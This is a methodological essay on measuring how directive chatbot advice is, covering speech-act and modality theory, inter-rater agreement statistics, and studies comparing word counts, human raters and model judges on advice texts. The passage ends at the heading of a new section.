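# Can Human Raters and Model Judges Agree on How Directive a Text Is?

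## What is being rated, and how agreement is measured

Directiveness is how strongly a text tells its reader to do or not do something. It matters for chatbots because people ask them for advice, and a chatbot can give the same advice as an order, a suggestion or something to think about. Researchers measure directiveness by having people or language models score replies. How closely people's scores match each other, and how closely a model's scores match theirs, depends a good deal on how each rater interprets directiveness.

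Suppose a user describes an unhappy relationship and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot could answer, "You need to leave him this week. Any therapist would tell you the same," or it could answer, "You could think about whether leaving is right for you." Nearly everyone would call the first reply pushier, but "pushier" covers several qualities, and a reply can have some of them without the others.

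The words "need to" make the reply directive. "Any therapist" adds implied authority, an unstated claim to have the standing to know or to decide. The reply gives no credentials but suggests that a whole profession would back it. "This week" adds pressure, meaning features that make it feel harder to decline or delay, such as urgency, guilt or threatened loss.

Each of these can occur without the others. "Please leave him, though I'm no expert and there's no hurry" is directive but claims no expertise or urgency. "What you describe is a textbook case of coercive control" sounds like a clinician but contains no instruction. "Whichever way you go, every week of waiting will cost you" warns against delay without favouring either choice. A rater with a single scale for pushiness might put all three sentences somewhere in the middle, and readers couldn't tell from the scores which feature the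 rater was responding to.

### Directives, "must" and hedges

Philosophers call the "need to" part a directive, which is a kind of speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act, roughly, as an act that a person can perform by openly meaning to perform it, such as promising, warning or requesting. J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), which began the modern study of such acts, put ordering, recommending and advising in one broad class with vetoing and appointing. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* objected that this class mixed different kinds of act, since appointing someone chairman makes him chairman rather than advocating anything. Searle defined a narrower class, directives, as attempts by a speaker to get the hearer to do something. Directives include orders, requests, pleas and advice, and they range from modest attempts,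 such as inviting or suggesting, to fierce ones, such as insisting.

By this definition, both relationship replies contain directives, since even the tentative one invites the user to think about leaving. They differ mainly in strength, which a yes-or-no label would probably miss.

Searle also distinguished the strength of a speech act from the status of the speaker. Suggesting a trip to the movies and insisting on one have the same aim but differ in strength. The speaker's status can change the act even when the wording stays the same. If a general asks a private to clean up the room, that is probably an order, but the same request from the private to the general is at most a suggestion. This is good support for rating directiveness and implied authority on separate scales. Pressure fits the scheme less neatly. Searle says an armed robber can order his victims to raise their hands because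 he holds a gun, and treats the gun as a source of status that no institution confers. For rating chatbot replies, it seems better to separate pressure from authority, because a reply can be very urgent without claiming any expertise.

Modal verbs pose a separate problem because English uses the same ones for different kinds of modality, linguists' term for expressing possibility and necessity. *Modality and Language* (von Fintel, 2006) distinguishes several kinds, including deontic modality, which concerns what is obligatory or permissible under some body of law or morals, and epistemic modality, which concerns what is possible or necessary given the available evidence. Wolfsdorf (2021) compares "He must be caught in traffic," a guess about where someone is, with "He must be caught and punished," a demand about what should happen to him.

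In casual conversation, "must" expresses a guess much more often than an obligation. Owan, Gini and Kang (2022), in *Quirk or Palmer*, had crowd workers label modal verbs in thousands of utterances from social conversations, with three workers per utterance. Of the 520 cases of "must" that received a majority label under their simpler scheme, 479 were labelled epistemic (a guess) and 35 deontic (an obligation). Under a finer scheme with eight labels, three workers read "That must have been terrible. Were you okay?" and one chose inference, one necessity and one possibility. But none of them took it for an instruction, so part of the disagreement was about the labels and not about what the speaker meant.

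"Need to" is ambiguous in a subtler way. Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, uses it for a legal obligation ("Car owners need to pay taxes") but groups such cases with necessities that come from someone's desires or goals. Von Fintel's example of the goal-driven kind is "To get home in time, you have to take a taxi", which is closer to information than to command. "You need to leave him" is a claim about means and ends if the user reads it as short for "if you want to be happy, you need to leave him", but an instruction if the user supplies no such goal. Because the reply doesn't settle which reading is meant, two conscientious raters could rate it differently.

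Deontic words also vary in strength. Wolfsdorf notes that "must" is stronger than "should", and von Fintel offers a test: "I should go to confession, but I'm not going to" sounds ordinary, but the same sentence with "must" sounds odd. Yet Wolfsdorf's own example of "must" is "You must see the new Eakins exhibition", which most people would hear as enthusiasm. At the weaker end, von Fintel points out that "You might try to put the key into this slot" has the force of a suggestion, although "might" usually signals uncertainty. The "could" in the tentative reply works the same way.

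Lakoff (1973) introduced hedging into linguistics in *Hedges*, and his definition, which Vlasyan quotes, covered "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Later writers separated the two directions. In *Stance and engagement*, based on 240 academic articles, Hyland (2005) calls words like "possible", "might" and "perhaps" hedges, because writers use them to withhold full commitment to a claim. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "obviously", express certainty. Hyland classes both as stance, the way writers present themselves and their judgements, and puts directives under engagement, the way writers deal with readers. This distinction is useful here because a boosted sentence can be barely directive ("Clearly, leaving is one option"), and a hedged one can still tell the reader to leave ("Perhaps just leave him"). Boosters seem more closely tied to implied authority. A sociologist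 whom Hyland interviewed described "building a façade of authority" in writing and wanting to sound committed even when uncertain.

### Why anyone wants the ratings

People ask chatbots for personal guidance, and some report following it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 6% were requests for guidance on what the person should do in their own life. About 12% of those, some 4,500 conversations, concerned relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Although these are self-reports, they are reason enough to study how the advice is given.

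A developer who wants to know whether a new model is bossier than the last one has to compare the two on many thousands of replies. People can rate some of them. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others who give advice in their work to rate replies to posts from a self-discipline forum. The raters scored their agreement with six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "The response is supportive and respectful of the recipient." A set of written instructions and scales like this is called a rubric. The team wrote its own statements because it found no validated set for this kind of everyday advice. None of the six concerns how strongly the reply tells the person what to do, so a reply written as an order could still score well on all of them.

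Panels like that are slow and expensive, and reading private conversations raises privacy problems. So researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model prompted to rate or label text (usually called LLM-as-a-judge). The prompt contains the rubric and the text, and the model returns a label. Researchers usually check a small sample against human labels before running the judge on the whole collection. Anthropic used a model judge to grade its guidance conversations for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising the user too readily. Its researchers revised the grading prompts and checked a small subset of results by hand, on conversations that users had given them permission to read, and they warn that the grader may still miscategorise some.

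Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran a larger exercise of the same kind on 1.5 million Claude conversations. A small model first screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks. A stronger model then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on several scales, including how far users hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the AI. The "authority projection" scale records how the user treats the AI ("you know better than me"). It differs from implied authority, which concerns what the reply claims for itself. Because a user can defer to a diffident chatbot or dismiss a pompous one, results on one scale should not stand in for results on the other.

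Kumar and colleagues chose human raters partly because they thought automated methods, including model judges, could miss the human perceptions that determine whether someone absorbs and follows advice. Testing that concern requires a measure of how closely two raters agree.

### Counting agreement

The obvious measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If two people each read 100 replies and mark every one as directive or not, their percent agreement is the number of replies they mark the same way.

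| | Rater B: directive | Rater B: not directive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: directive** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Rater A: not directive** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If two raters match on 80 of 100 replies, percent agreement is 0.80. But two people who never read the replies would also match on many of them. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that raters who pick at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. A scheme with fewer labels therefore gets higher agreement by chance alone. In the modal-verb study, Owan and colleagues report nearly the same percent agreement for their eight-label scheme (0.58) and their three-label one (0.60). If all labels were equally likely, chance agreement would be 0.125 with eight labels and 0.33 with three. On that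 assumption, raters achieved about 0.52 of the agreement available beyond chance with eight labels and about 0.40 with three.

Cohen's kappa makes the same correction with each rater's actual habits in place of equal odds. If Ao is observed agreement and Ae the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Kappa divides the raters' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In the table, each rater says "directive" half the time. If they did so regardless of what they read, both would say "directive" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the replies and both would say "not directive" on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. When nearly all the texts get the same label, kappa can be near zero even though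 the raters agree on almost all of them.

A score of 0.60, here from two raters who agree on four replies in five, falls below the customary threshold of 0.67 that Artstein and Poesio mention. They also describe long arguments over whether any fixed threshold makes sense.

Kappa doesn't always fall when one rater uses a label more often than the other, which matters for model judges. Suppose rater A had said "directive" in all 20 disagreements. A would then apply the label to 60 replies and B to 40. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement falls to 0.48, so kappa rises slightly, to about 0.62. Artstein and Poesio think this is less paradoxical than critics have suggested. Still, anyone comparing a model with people should look at how often each uses the label as well as at kappa.

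Kappa in its basic form also treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a scale from 1 to 5, though, a 4 against a 5 is a quibble and a 1 against a 5 is a different reading of the text. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by counting disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average observed disagreement between ratings of the same text. De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of text or rater. The researcher chooses a distance measure, which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts. For numerical scores, researchers usually use the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits crowd work, where hardly anyone rates every text. For plain labels, alpha is almost the same as kappa when the raters use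 the labels equally often. In the table, Do is 0.20 and De is just over 0.50, so alpha is again about 0.60. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distance measures give different alphas for the same data, so an alpha reported without its distance measure is hard to interpret.

For numerical ratings many researchers prefer the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It starts from a split of the variation in scores. Some of it exists because the texts really differ (call this Vt), and some because raters give different scores to the same text (Ve). In its simplest form, the ICC for a single rating is

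ICC(single) = Vt / (Vt + Ve)

If Vt is 2 and Ve is 3, the ICC is 0.40, which means that one person's score is mostly noise from that person. Averaging helps, because the idiosyncrasies of different raters partly cancel. For the mean of k raters,

ICC(average) = Vt / (Vt + Ve/k)

With five raters the same numbers give 2 / (2 + 0.6), or about 0.77, even though the individual ratings haven't changed. The 0.40 is the reliability of a single rater, and the 0.77 is the reliability of the panel's mean, a form of what researchers call a consensus rating. Papers report both kinds, sometimes without saying which, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will badly misjudge how much people agree.

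The ICC also depends on how varied the texts are. If the same raters score a batch of uniformly mild replies, so that Vt drops to 0.5, the single-rater figure falls to 0.14 even though the raters are no more erratic than before. Some versions of the ICC count a constant difference between raters as disagreement, while others ignore it. Under the versions that ignore it, a model judge that scores every reply exactly one point higher than people do would appear to agree with them perfectly.

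Looser measures of agreement should be read with caution. Sharma and colleagues validated their judge by reporting that over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. That is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A judge that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people rated none, mild or moderate, and would miss only the severe ones. The figure shows that large errors were rare, but not that the judge and the human raters draw the line between mild and moderate in the same place.

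These statistics apply both to agreement between people and to agreement between a model judge and people. They measure reliability, the degree to which raters match, rather than validity, which is whether the ratings capture what they are supposed to capture. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, raters who think the user ought to stay in the relationship might all score the therapist reply as high in pressure because they dislike the advice, which would produce a high kappa. Similarly, a judge that only counted "must" and "need to" would agree perfectly with a second copy of itself, even if those counts were a poor measure of directiveness.

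### Where directiveness lies

Judging whether a rating is valid requires some idea of where directiveness is found, and opinions differ on this. On the wording view, directiveness lies in the text's imperatives, its use of "must" and "need to", and its lack of hedges. Rating then means detecting these markers, so any careful reader with a good list of them, human or model, should reach the same score. A crude list would confuse the two meanings of "must", obligation and inference, though a better list might distinguish them.

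On the act view, directiveness is a property of what the speaker is doing with the words in a particular setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat, and which of these it is can't be determined from its meaning or grammar. A trained rater who can see the conversation may be able to tell, but may also want to know the speaker's standing, which theories of deontic and epistemic authority address. Even specialists find some cases hard, such as whether asking someone if they intend to quit smoking also suggests that they quit. The encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that it does, but describes other philosophers who argue that it does. The same doubt applies to "Have you thought about leaving him?"

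On the reader view, how directive a text is depends on how the person receiving it experiences it. Austin distinguished urging from persuading. I can urge you to leave by saying that I urge you, but I can't persuade you by saying that I persuade you, because persuasion depends on its effect on you. If directiveness is more like persuasion, the tentative reply may feel like strong pressure to a user who is already close to leaving and like very little to someone else. Raters who disagree may each be right about their own reading, and averaging their scores would hide the differences between readers that are worth knowing about.

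If wording determines how directive a text is, untrained people should agree closely, and a competent model should agree with them. If it depends on the act the text performs, agreement should improve when raters have training and context. If it depends on the reader, some disagreement should remain under any rubric and should follow differences between readers. Testing these views requires finding out how closely raters have agreed on each quality, what human standard is fair for a model judge, whether people and models respond to the same features of a text, and which rating designs bring raters closer together.

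## The view that directiveness lies in the wording

If directiveness lies in the wording, it can be measured without asking readers how a reply felt. "You need to leave him" contains "need to" whoever reads it, and a program can find that phrase in a million replies at almost no cost. Two researchers who run the same count get the same number, and anyone can check it against the text. Impressions are harder to check, since a rater who dislikes the advice may score it as pushier than it is, and a model judge's scores may be biased towards its own writing style. Van Nuenen (2026) counted words to compare chatbot advice with human advice in *Recognition Without Authorization*, partly because he thought it circular to have one language model assess others.

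The view is also plausible as a claim about language. People follow recipes, road signs and safety notices without meeting whoever wrote them, so the wording must account for much of how directive these texts are.

### Hedges, modals and a scale of requests

Lakoff's work on hedges suggested that small words change meaning by degrees. He borrowed fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and treated "sort of" as an operation on degrees of truth. For example, "sort of a bird" suits a penguin better than a robin. Hyland's lists of hedges and boosters gave researchers words to count, and others have marked hedges by hand in large collections of text. In one of these, BioScope, annotators marked expressions of uncertainty and negation in biomedical writing, along with the part of the sentence each one applies to, called its scope. Scope matters for advice too, since "you should leave"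 and "you should not feel you have to leave" share most of their important words but give different advice.

Palmer sorted modal verbs by meaning into deontic, epistemic and dynamic kinds. The dynamic kind covers ability and willingness, as in "I can swim". "You can leave" is dynamic if it means that nothing stops the user from going, and deontic if it gives her permission to go. Dynamic uses are common in conversation. When Owan and colleagues had crowd workers apply Palmer's scheme to conversational utterances, about 41% of those with a majority label were labeled dynamic.

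The most explicit ranking of forms is for requests. Shoshana Blum-Kulka and her colleagues developed it in a project on requests and apologies in different languages. *Requests and apologies* (Blum-Kulka and Olshtain, 1984) described the project while it was still under way. The full scale has nine steps. In these examples, a friend uses each step to get someone to move out.

| Step | Form | Example | Group |
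|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imperative | "Move out this week." | Direct |
| 2 | Performative (names the act) | "I'm telling you to move out this week." | Direct |
| 3 | Hedged performative | "I'd like to ask you to move out this week." | Direct |
| 4 | Obligation statement | "You'll have to move out this week." | Direct |
| 5 | Want statement | "I want you to move out this week." | Direct |
| 6 | Suggestion formula | "How about moving out this week?" | Conventionally indirect |
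| 7 | Question about ability or willingness | "Could you move out this week?" | Conventionally indirect |
| 8 | Strong hint | "Your sister's spare room is free this week." | Unconventionally indirect |
| 9 | Mild hint | "I never slept well in a house like that." | Unconventionally indirect |

Most of the scale fits the wording view well, because a coder can recognise an imperative, a "how about" or a "could you" from the grammar. Alduaij (2014), a thesis on how Kuwaiti learners of English make requests, uses six strategies in the same order and codes softening devices separately. Under that scheme, "Move out, please, if you can bear to" is direct but heavily softened, which seems a fairer description than a single score for directness and softening together.

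Nothing in a hint like "Your sister's spare room is free this week" marks it as a request, so the coder has to work out what the speaker wants. The scale also measures how openly someone makes a request, not how hard they push. "Have a seat" is an imperative but hardly pushes at all. "Could you step out of the car?" is six steps further down the scale, but from a police officer it is an overt display of power. Advice also differs from most requests because it is supposed to benefit the listener rather than the speaker. Most people would hear "Get some rest" as kind, even though it is as blunt as "Move out".

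### How people rank the words

A survey published in 2010 tested the modal words. The researchers wrote to all 1,332 people registered for the 2008 conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Of the 445 who replied, more than half had experience of developing clinical guidelines. Respondents read recommendations containing 12 deontic terms. For each one, they used a slider from 0 (no obligation) to 100 (full obligation) to rate how much obligation they thought the guideline's authors intended.

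"Must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33, so most respondents saw "may" as mildly binding even though grammar books list it under permission. The other terms, including "should", fell in between, and the answers for them varied widely and overlapped. Similarly, in a later survey, 136 German-speaking guideline developers agreed that "must" and "must not" were highly binding but disagreed more about the words for strong and weak recommendations.

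This is awkward for the wording view, because much advice falls in that middle range. *Flying blind?*, a review of guidelines on monitoring chronic diseases, covers 103 recommendations from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. None used "must", 89 used "should" and 14 used "consider".

Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* provides better evidence for the view. It tested whether people share a ranking of words for social norms. In the first study, online participants ordered 23 terms, from permissions such as "optional" up to "mandatory", or from permissions up to "illegal". Participants in later studies gave numerical ratings. Average ranks and average ratings correlated at 0.98 for the terms used in both of the first two studies, and a word's average rating hardly changed when different words surrounded it. The final scale of prescriptions, rated from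 1 to 11, ran from "suggested" (5.4) through "encouraged" (6.3), "called for" (7.3) and "expected" (8.9) to "required" (10.3).

Individuals agreed less than those averages suggest. For prescriptions and prohibitions, the single-rater ICC ranged from 0.35 to 0.69 across the four studies before Malle removed participants whose answers went against the group's. Averaging compensates for this disagreement. In the first study the ICC for prescriptions was 0.37, but with about 45 people ranking the words, the reliability of their mean works out at about 0.96. A researcher could therefore build a dependable dictionary of word strengths, but any one reader might still differ from it considerably. Malle's participants also saw the words without any particular action attached, and he leaves open whether "unacceptable" means the same thing when it describes different actions.

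In *Evidence-informed language*, Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked 1,620 doctors and medical students in German-speaking countries how they would act on strong and weak treatment recommendations. For a strong recommendation, 87% said they would give the treatment to all eligible patients. For a weak one, 9% said all, 47% said selected patients, and 44% said they would only consider it. Asked how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat, they answered 88 on average for the strong recommendation (standard deviation 14) and 46 for the weak one (standard deviation 25).

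The same survey tested two hedges. In it, 87% of respondents read "could improve life expectancy" as a weaker claim than "causes improved life expectancy". Only 48.5% read "is associated with improved life expectancy" as weaker, although some medical journal editors had proposed that phrase to mark weaker evidence. About half of readers may not recognize a phrase as a hedge even when experts classify it as one.

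A word's rank can also depend on the grading system it belongs to. The German guidelines in *Flying blind?* use "should" for their top grade, above "ought to" and "may be considered", whereas the English ones place "should" below "must". The reviewers could still grade 162 of the 163 recommendations from their wording because they knew which system each guideline followed. Nearby words can also change a modal's force. *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation*, a review of British veterinary guidelines, quotes a sentence saying that "ideally" vets should not use antibiotics preventively, and that they "should certainly not" do so routinely. A simple count of "should" would treat these two instructions as equally strong.

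People can agree on how strong a recommendation is and still disagree about what they have been told to do. The Norwegian GPs in *To neutrally offer or strongly recommend?* discussed a guideline with a strong recommendation to "offer" pregnant women a glucose test. One doctor took it to mean that he should mention the test and leave the choice to the patient. Another thought the women should have the test unless they were very young or very thin. The word "strong" applied to the offer, and the doctors could not be certain from it how hard to press the patient.

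Some communities avoid this problem by formally defining the words. RFC 2119, an internet standards document by Scott Bradner, defines MUST as an absolute requirement and SHOULD as something that a reader may have valid reasons to ignore after weighing the consequences. In *must and should figured out*, von Fintel jokes that linguists can stop puzzling over the two words because this document has settled the matter. The definitions work for engineers who have agreed to use them, but chatbot users have made no such agreement.

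### Labelling words in leases, papers and conversation

Contracts come closer to the engineers' position, since lawyers draft them in a fairly fixed vocabulary. For *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) created the LexDeMod collection from 23 leases. Crowd workers read each sentence from the standpoint of one party, such as the tenant, chose every type of obligation or right that applied, and highlighted the words that expressed each one. Three workers labelled each of roughly 500 sentences, so the team could calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each type.

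| Type | What it means for the named party | Typical wording | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Has to do or have something | "shall", "agrees" | 0.82 |
| Permission | Is allowed to do or have something | "may" | 0.82 |
| No obligation | Doesn't have to | "shall not be required to" | 0.76 |
| Entitlement | Has a right to something | "shall have the right to" | 0.68 |
| Prohibition | Is forbidden | "shall not", "may not" | 0.44 |
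| No entitlement | Has no right | "shall have no right to" | 0.41 |

Average agreement, including sentences with none of these types, was 0.65. Workers agreed well on plain duties and permissions, which are the types closest to telling someone what to do. They agreed poorly on prohibitions, which is surprising because Malle's participants agreed at least as well about words of prohibition as about words of prescription. This is partly because prohibitions were rare, and chance-corrected statistics tend to be lower for rare labels. But "no obligation" was not much more common and reached 0.76. Negation seems a likelier cause. "Shall not" is among the most common wordings for prohibition, no obligation and no entitlement, and workers also have to decide whom it binds. One sentence barred changes to building plans without the approval of both landlord and tenant. One worker labelled it a prohibition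 on the landlord, while another found that none of the types applied to the landlord, and one of the authors ruled that the second worker was correct.

LexDeMod also shows the limits of plain word lists. The team wrote a list for each type and tested the lists on a separate part of the collection, where they classified 48% of sentences correctly. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 38%, and language models trained on the labelled sentences scored between 71% and 73%. "Shall" made up 44.6% of all the highlighted wordings, but it can mark more than one type at once. In "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord", it marks an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord, which no list of isolated words can capture. About a fifth of the highlighted wordings contained no modal verb at all, for example "agrees to" or "is responsible for".

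This is not much of a problem for the wording view. The trained models had only the text and did far better than the list, so the information was in the wording, but in whole sentences, with their subjects and objects, rather than in single words.

Scientific prose is harder to label. Henning, Macher and colleagues (2022), in *MIST*, labelled 3,737 modal verbs in papers from five fields with seven functions, including capability, speculation, inference and deontic use, and allowed more than one label per verb. They had good reason to calculate kappa separately for each pairing of verb and label, since pooled scores would make raters look reliable even if they could only tell "can" from "must". Agreement was high for some pairings and lower for rare ones. One team member then reviewed every case, and her labels matched the majority exactly in 62% of cases and overlapped with it in 90.5%. Many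 of the disagreements involved verbs with several possible readings.

In scientific papers, "must" received 444 deontic labels and 63 for inference. In MoVerb, the conversations that Owan and colleagues labelled, it expressed guesses far more often than obligations. A count of "must" would therefore mostly track obligation in scientific papers and guesswork in conversations. "Should" was steadier, with a deontic majority in both collections. Many of the deontic uses of "must" in science also direct nobody. One example from MIST says that a proton "must have" a certain energy to reach the space station, a requirement that the reader could hardly act on.

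Workers labelling the verbs in MoVerb's 4,540 conversational utterances agreed only about 60% of the time, even before correcting for chance. Some disagreements came from labels that workers used interchangeably, such as inference and logical necessity. Others came from workers labelling what they could infer from the sentence rather than what the verb meant. "I may go to the store today" often received "ability" as well as "possibility", presumably because someone who may go is also able to. Workers disagreed just as much on longer utterances, so a little more text of the same kind doesn't seem to help.

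Contracts have several advantages over chat. They rarely contain speculation, so the most troublesome ambiguity of "must" hardly comes up. They also name the parties, and the LexDeMod team left out sentences that didn't mention one. The raters differed too. The LexDeMod workers had passed a ten-question test and received feedback, and three of them did most of the labelling, while scores of people contributed to MoVerb. But the biggest advantage may be that both parties to a lease know before reading it that its terms are binding, so "shall" only has to specify who owes what. When a chatbot writes "you should", the user has to decide whether it is an instruction, an opinion or just encouragement.

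### Counting words in 11,565 pieces of advice

Van Nuenen's study is the fullest test of word counting on advice. He took posts from October 2025 to January 2026 on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where users vote on each other's comments. He kept the 11,565 posts that had at least one substantial comment with a score of five or more, and used the highest-voted such comment on each as the human advice. He then gave the text of each post, with no instructions, to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's Ministral 8B and DeepSeek v3.2.

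Three of his measures are simple ratios:

certainty = boosters / (boosters + hedges)

modality = deontic modals / (deontic + epistemic modals)

leaving = "leave" words / ("leave" words + "stay" words)

The boosters, adapted from Hyland, include "clearly", "definitely" and "never", and the hedges include "might", "perhaps" and "I think". The deontic list consists of "should", "must", "ought", "need to" and "have to", and the epistemic list consists of "might", "could", "may", "would" and "can". "Leave" words include "divorce", "dump" and "run", and "stay" words include "communicate", "forgive" and "work on".

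A fourth measure, of permission, has four levels: explicit authorisation ("you can leave"), conditional authorisation ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), affirmation of values ("you deserve better") and sympathy ("that sounds really hard"). Van Nuenen counts the first two as action and the last two as validation, and compares how often each occurs.

| | Top human comments | DeepSeek | Gemini | Ministral | GPT-4.1-nano |
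|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Modality | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Leaving | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Action to validation | 5:1 | 0.4:1 | 0.3:1 | 0.2:1 | 0.2:1 |

Every model scored as less directive than the human commenters on every measure. Yet the models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as people did, so they seemed to detect the same warning signs. On 891 posts, all four models chose a category involving harm when asked separately to classify the problem, but their leaving ratio on those posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the human comments. Van Nuenen calls this recognition without authorisation, meaning that the models identify the harm but don't tell the user to act on it.

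The permission result looks the most dramatic but is the hardest to interpret, because a ratio of action to validation can fall when a model grants less permission or when it adds more sympathy. Van Nuenen says that sympathy accounts for most of the reversal. The models used sympathetic phrases more than a hundred times as often as people did. The reply "I'm so sorry. That sounds really hard. You can leave" would score as mostly validation, though it gives the same permission as "You can leave" alone.

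He also argues that the models hold back however clear the case is. As evidence, he selected 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying human comments used leave-oriented language. The leaving ratio of the top comments rose from 0.58 to 0.87 on these posts, while the models' ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.57, a wider gap than usual. Some widening was inevitable, because he chose the posts for their human "leave" words. The models' ratios also rose by about as much in proportion, by factors of 1.4 to 1.7 compared with 1.5 for the human comments. That looks to me more like a consistently milder style that still responds to the situation than like a fixed ceiling.

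Reddit's voting also rewards blunt advice, and van Nuenen says the forum represents an extreme rather than typical human advice. The models were chosen partly because they were cheap, and stronger ones might behave differently. So the study supports the claim that these four models wrote less directively than this forum's favourite commenters, but it doesn't establish that chatbots in general are less directive than people.

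Van Nuenen checked his measures by having two coders compare 50 pairs of human and model replies. For each pair, they judged which reply was more certain, more in favour of leaving and more therapeutic in tone. They could also answer that the two were equal or that the question didn't apply. The coders picked the same reply in 24 of 25 cases for certainty, 20 of 20 for leaving and 44 of 44 for therapeutic tone.

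Those figures are less impressive than they look, because they include only the pairs where both coders saw a clear difference. This excludes 25 of the 50 pairs for certainty and 30 for leaving. If the coders disagreed on all the excluded pairs, their overall agreement would be 48% for certainty and 40% for leaving. If they both answered "equal" or "doesn't apply" every time, it would be 98% and 100%. The actual figures lie somewhere between. The coders hardly ever made opposite judgements, but van Nuenen reports that one often saw no difference where the other saw a slight one.

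The check has other gaps. The coders' judgements leaned the same way overall as the word counts, but van Nuenen compares the coders only with each other and doesn't report how often they and the lists picked the same reply in a given pair. A coder could probably also guess which reply came from a chatbot, since Reddit users don't usually write "Thank you for sharing your story", and that guess might have influenced their judgement. The exercise also left out the modality ratio and the permission scale, so only the phrase lists support the permission finding.

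### When the form misleads

Single sentences can defeat the lists easily. The first sentence below opened a real comment on the forum, and the other three are invented.

| Sentence | Certainty | Modality | Leaving | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is textbook abuse. Leave." | No score | No score | 1 | An order to go |
| "You definitely should not feel that you have to leave." | 1 | 1 | 1 | Reassurance that she needn't go |
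| "You could stay, but next time he might not stop." | 0 | 0 | 0 | A grave warning to go |
| "Do whatever feels right to you." | No score | No score | No score | A refusal to direct |

The plainest order of the four contains none of the listed modals, because English imperatives don't need one. The reassurance gets the highest possible score on all three measures, and the warning gets the lowest. A program that recognised imperatives would detect "Leave", but it would also score "Do whatever feels right to you" as an order. One that tracked the scope of "not" would handle the reassurance. The warning is much harder to detect, since its force comes from what the reader knows about "next time".

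Defenders of word counts have a good reply, which van Nuenen makes himself: his lists are for finding broad differences across thousands of replies, not for judging any one of them. The reply is sound under a condition that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a proportion *p* of the replies from some source really are directive. If the list flags a share *s* of those correctly and a share *f* of the others by mistake, then the measured proportion is

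m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

When *s* and *f* are the same for two sources, A and B, the measured difference between them is

m(A) − m(B) = (s − f) · (p(A) − p(B))

A poor list therefore makes the measured difference smaller than the true one but keeps its direction, provided the list flags directive replies more often than other replies. With 11,565 pairs, even a much smaller difference would show up.

The list gives a biased comparison when it works better on one source than on the other. Suppose half of all human replies and half of all model replies tell the user to leave. If the list catches 90% of the human ones and 60% of the model ones, with no false alarms, it will report 45% against 30% when the true difference is zero. This is a real danger here because people and chatbots phrase things differently. GPT-4.1-nano ended one reply by suggesting "reconsidering the relationship altogether",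 which hints at leaving without using any of the "leave" words. Other errors have the opposite effect. The modality ratio omits every bare "Leave" or "Run" from a human commenter, which makes the humans look less directive than they were.

I doubt that such errors could explain all of van Nuenen's findings, because the differences are large and the coders' overall judgements leaned the same way. But we can't tell from a single list how large the true difference is, and results from different lists can even change in opposite directions. When van Nuenen told the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommendations to leave by 38%, but the permission gap grew by 77%. Whether the instruction made the models more directive depends on which of these one takes directiveness to be, and we can't determine that from the wording alone.

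Replacing the lists with a trained classifier would help with negation and with who is telling whom to do what, as it did for leases, but the classifier would have to be trained on the kind of text it will classify. Henning and colleagues trained one model on examples from news articles and another on the same number from scientific papers, then tested both on scientific papers. The news-trained model's F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 24 to 37 points lower, depending on the verb. The six modal verbs were the same in both kinds of text, but writers used them for different purposes.

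## The view that directiveness lies in the act, and trained raters can recognise it

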